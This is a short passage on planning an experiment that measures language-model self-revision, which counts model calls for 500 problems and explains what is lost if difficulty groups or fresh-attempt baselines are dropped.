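For 500 problems, a simple test of one revision takes 1,000 calls to the model. Running a first answer, a revision and a fresh attempt four times each, plus eight separate attempts to measure difficulty, takes 10,000. An experimenter who can't run that many could drop the difficulty groups and still measure the average gain. Dropping the fresh attempts would save 2,000 calls, but the experimenter could no longer tell how many of the corrections another try would have produced.
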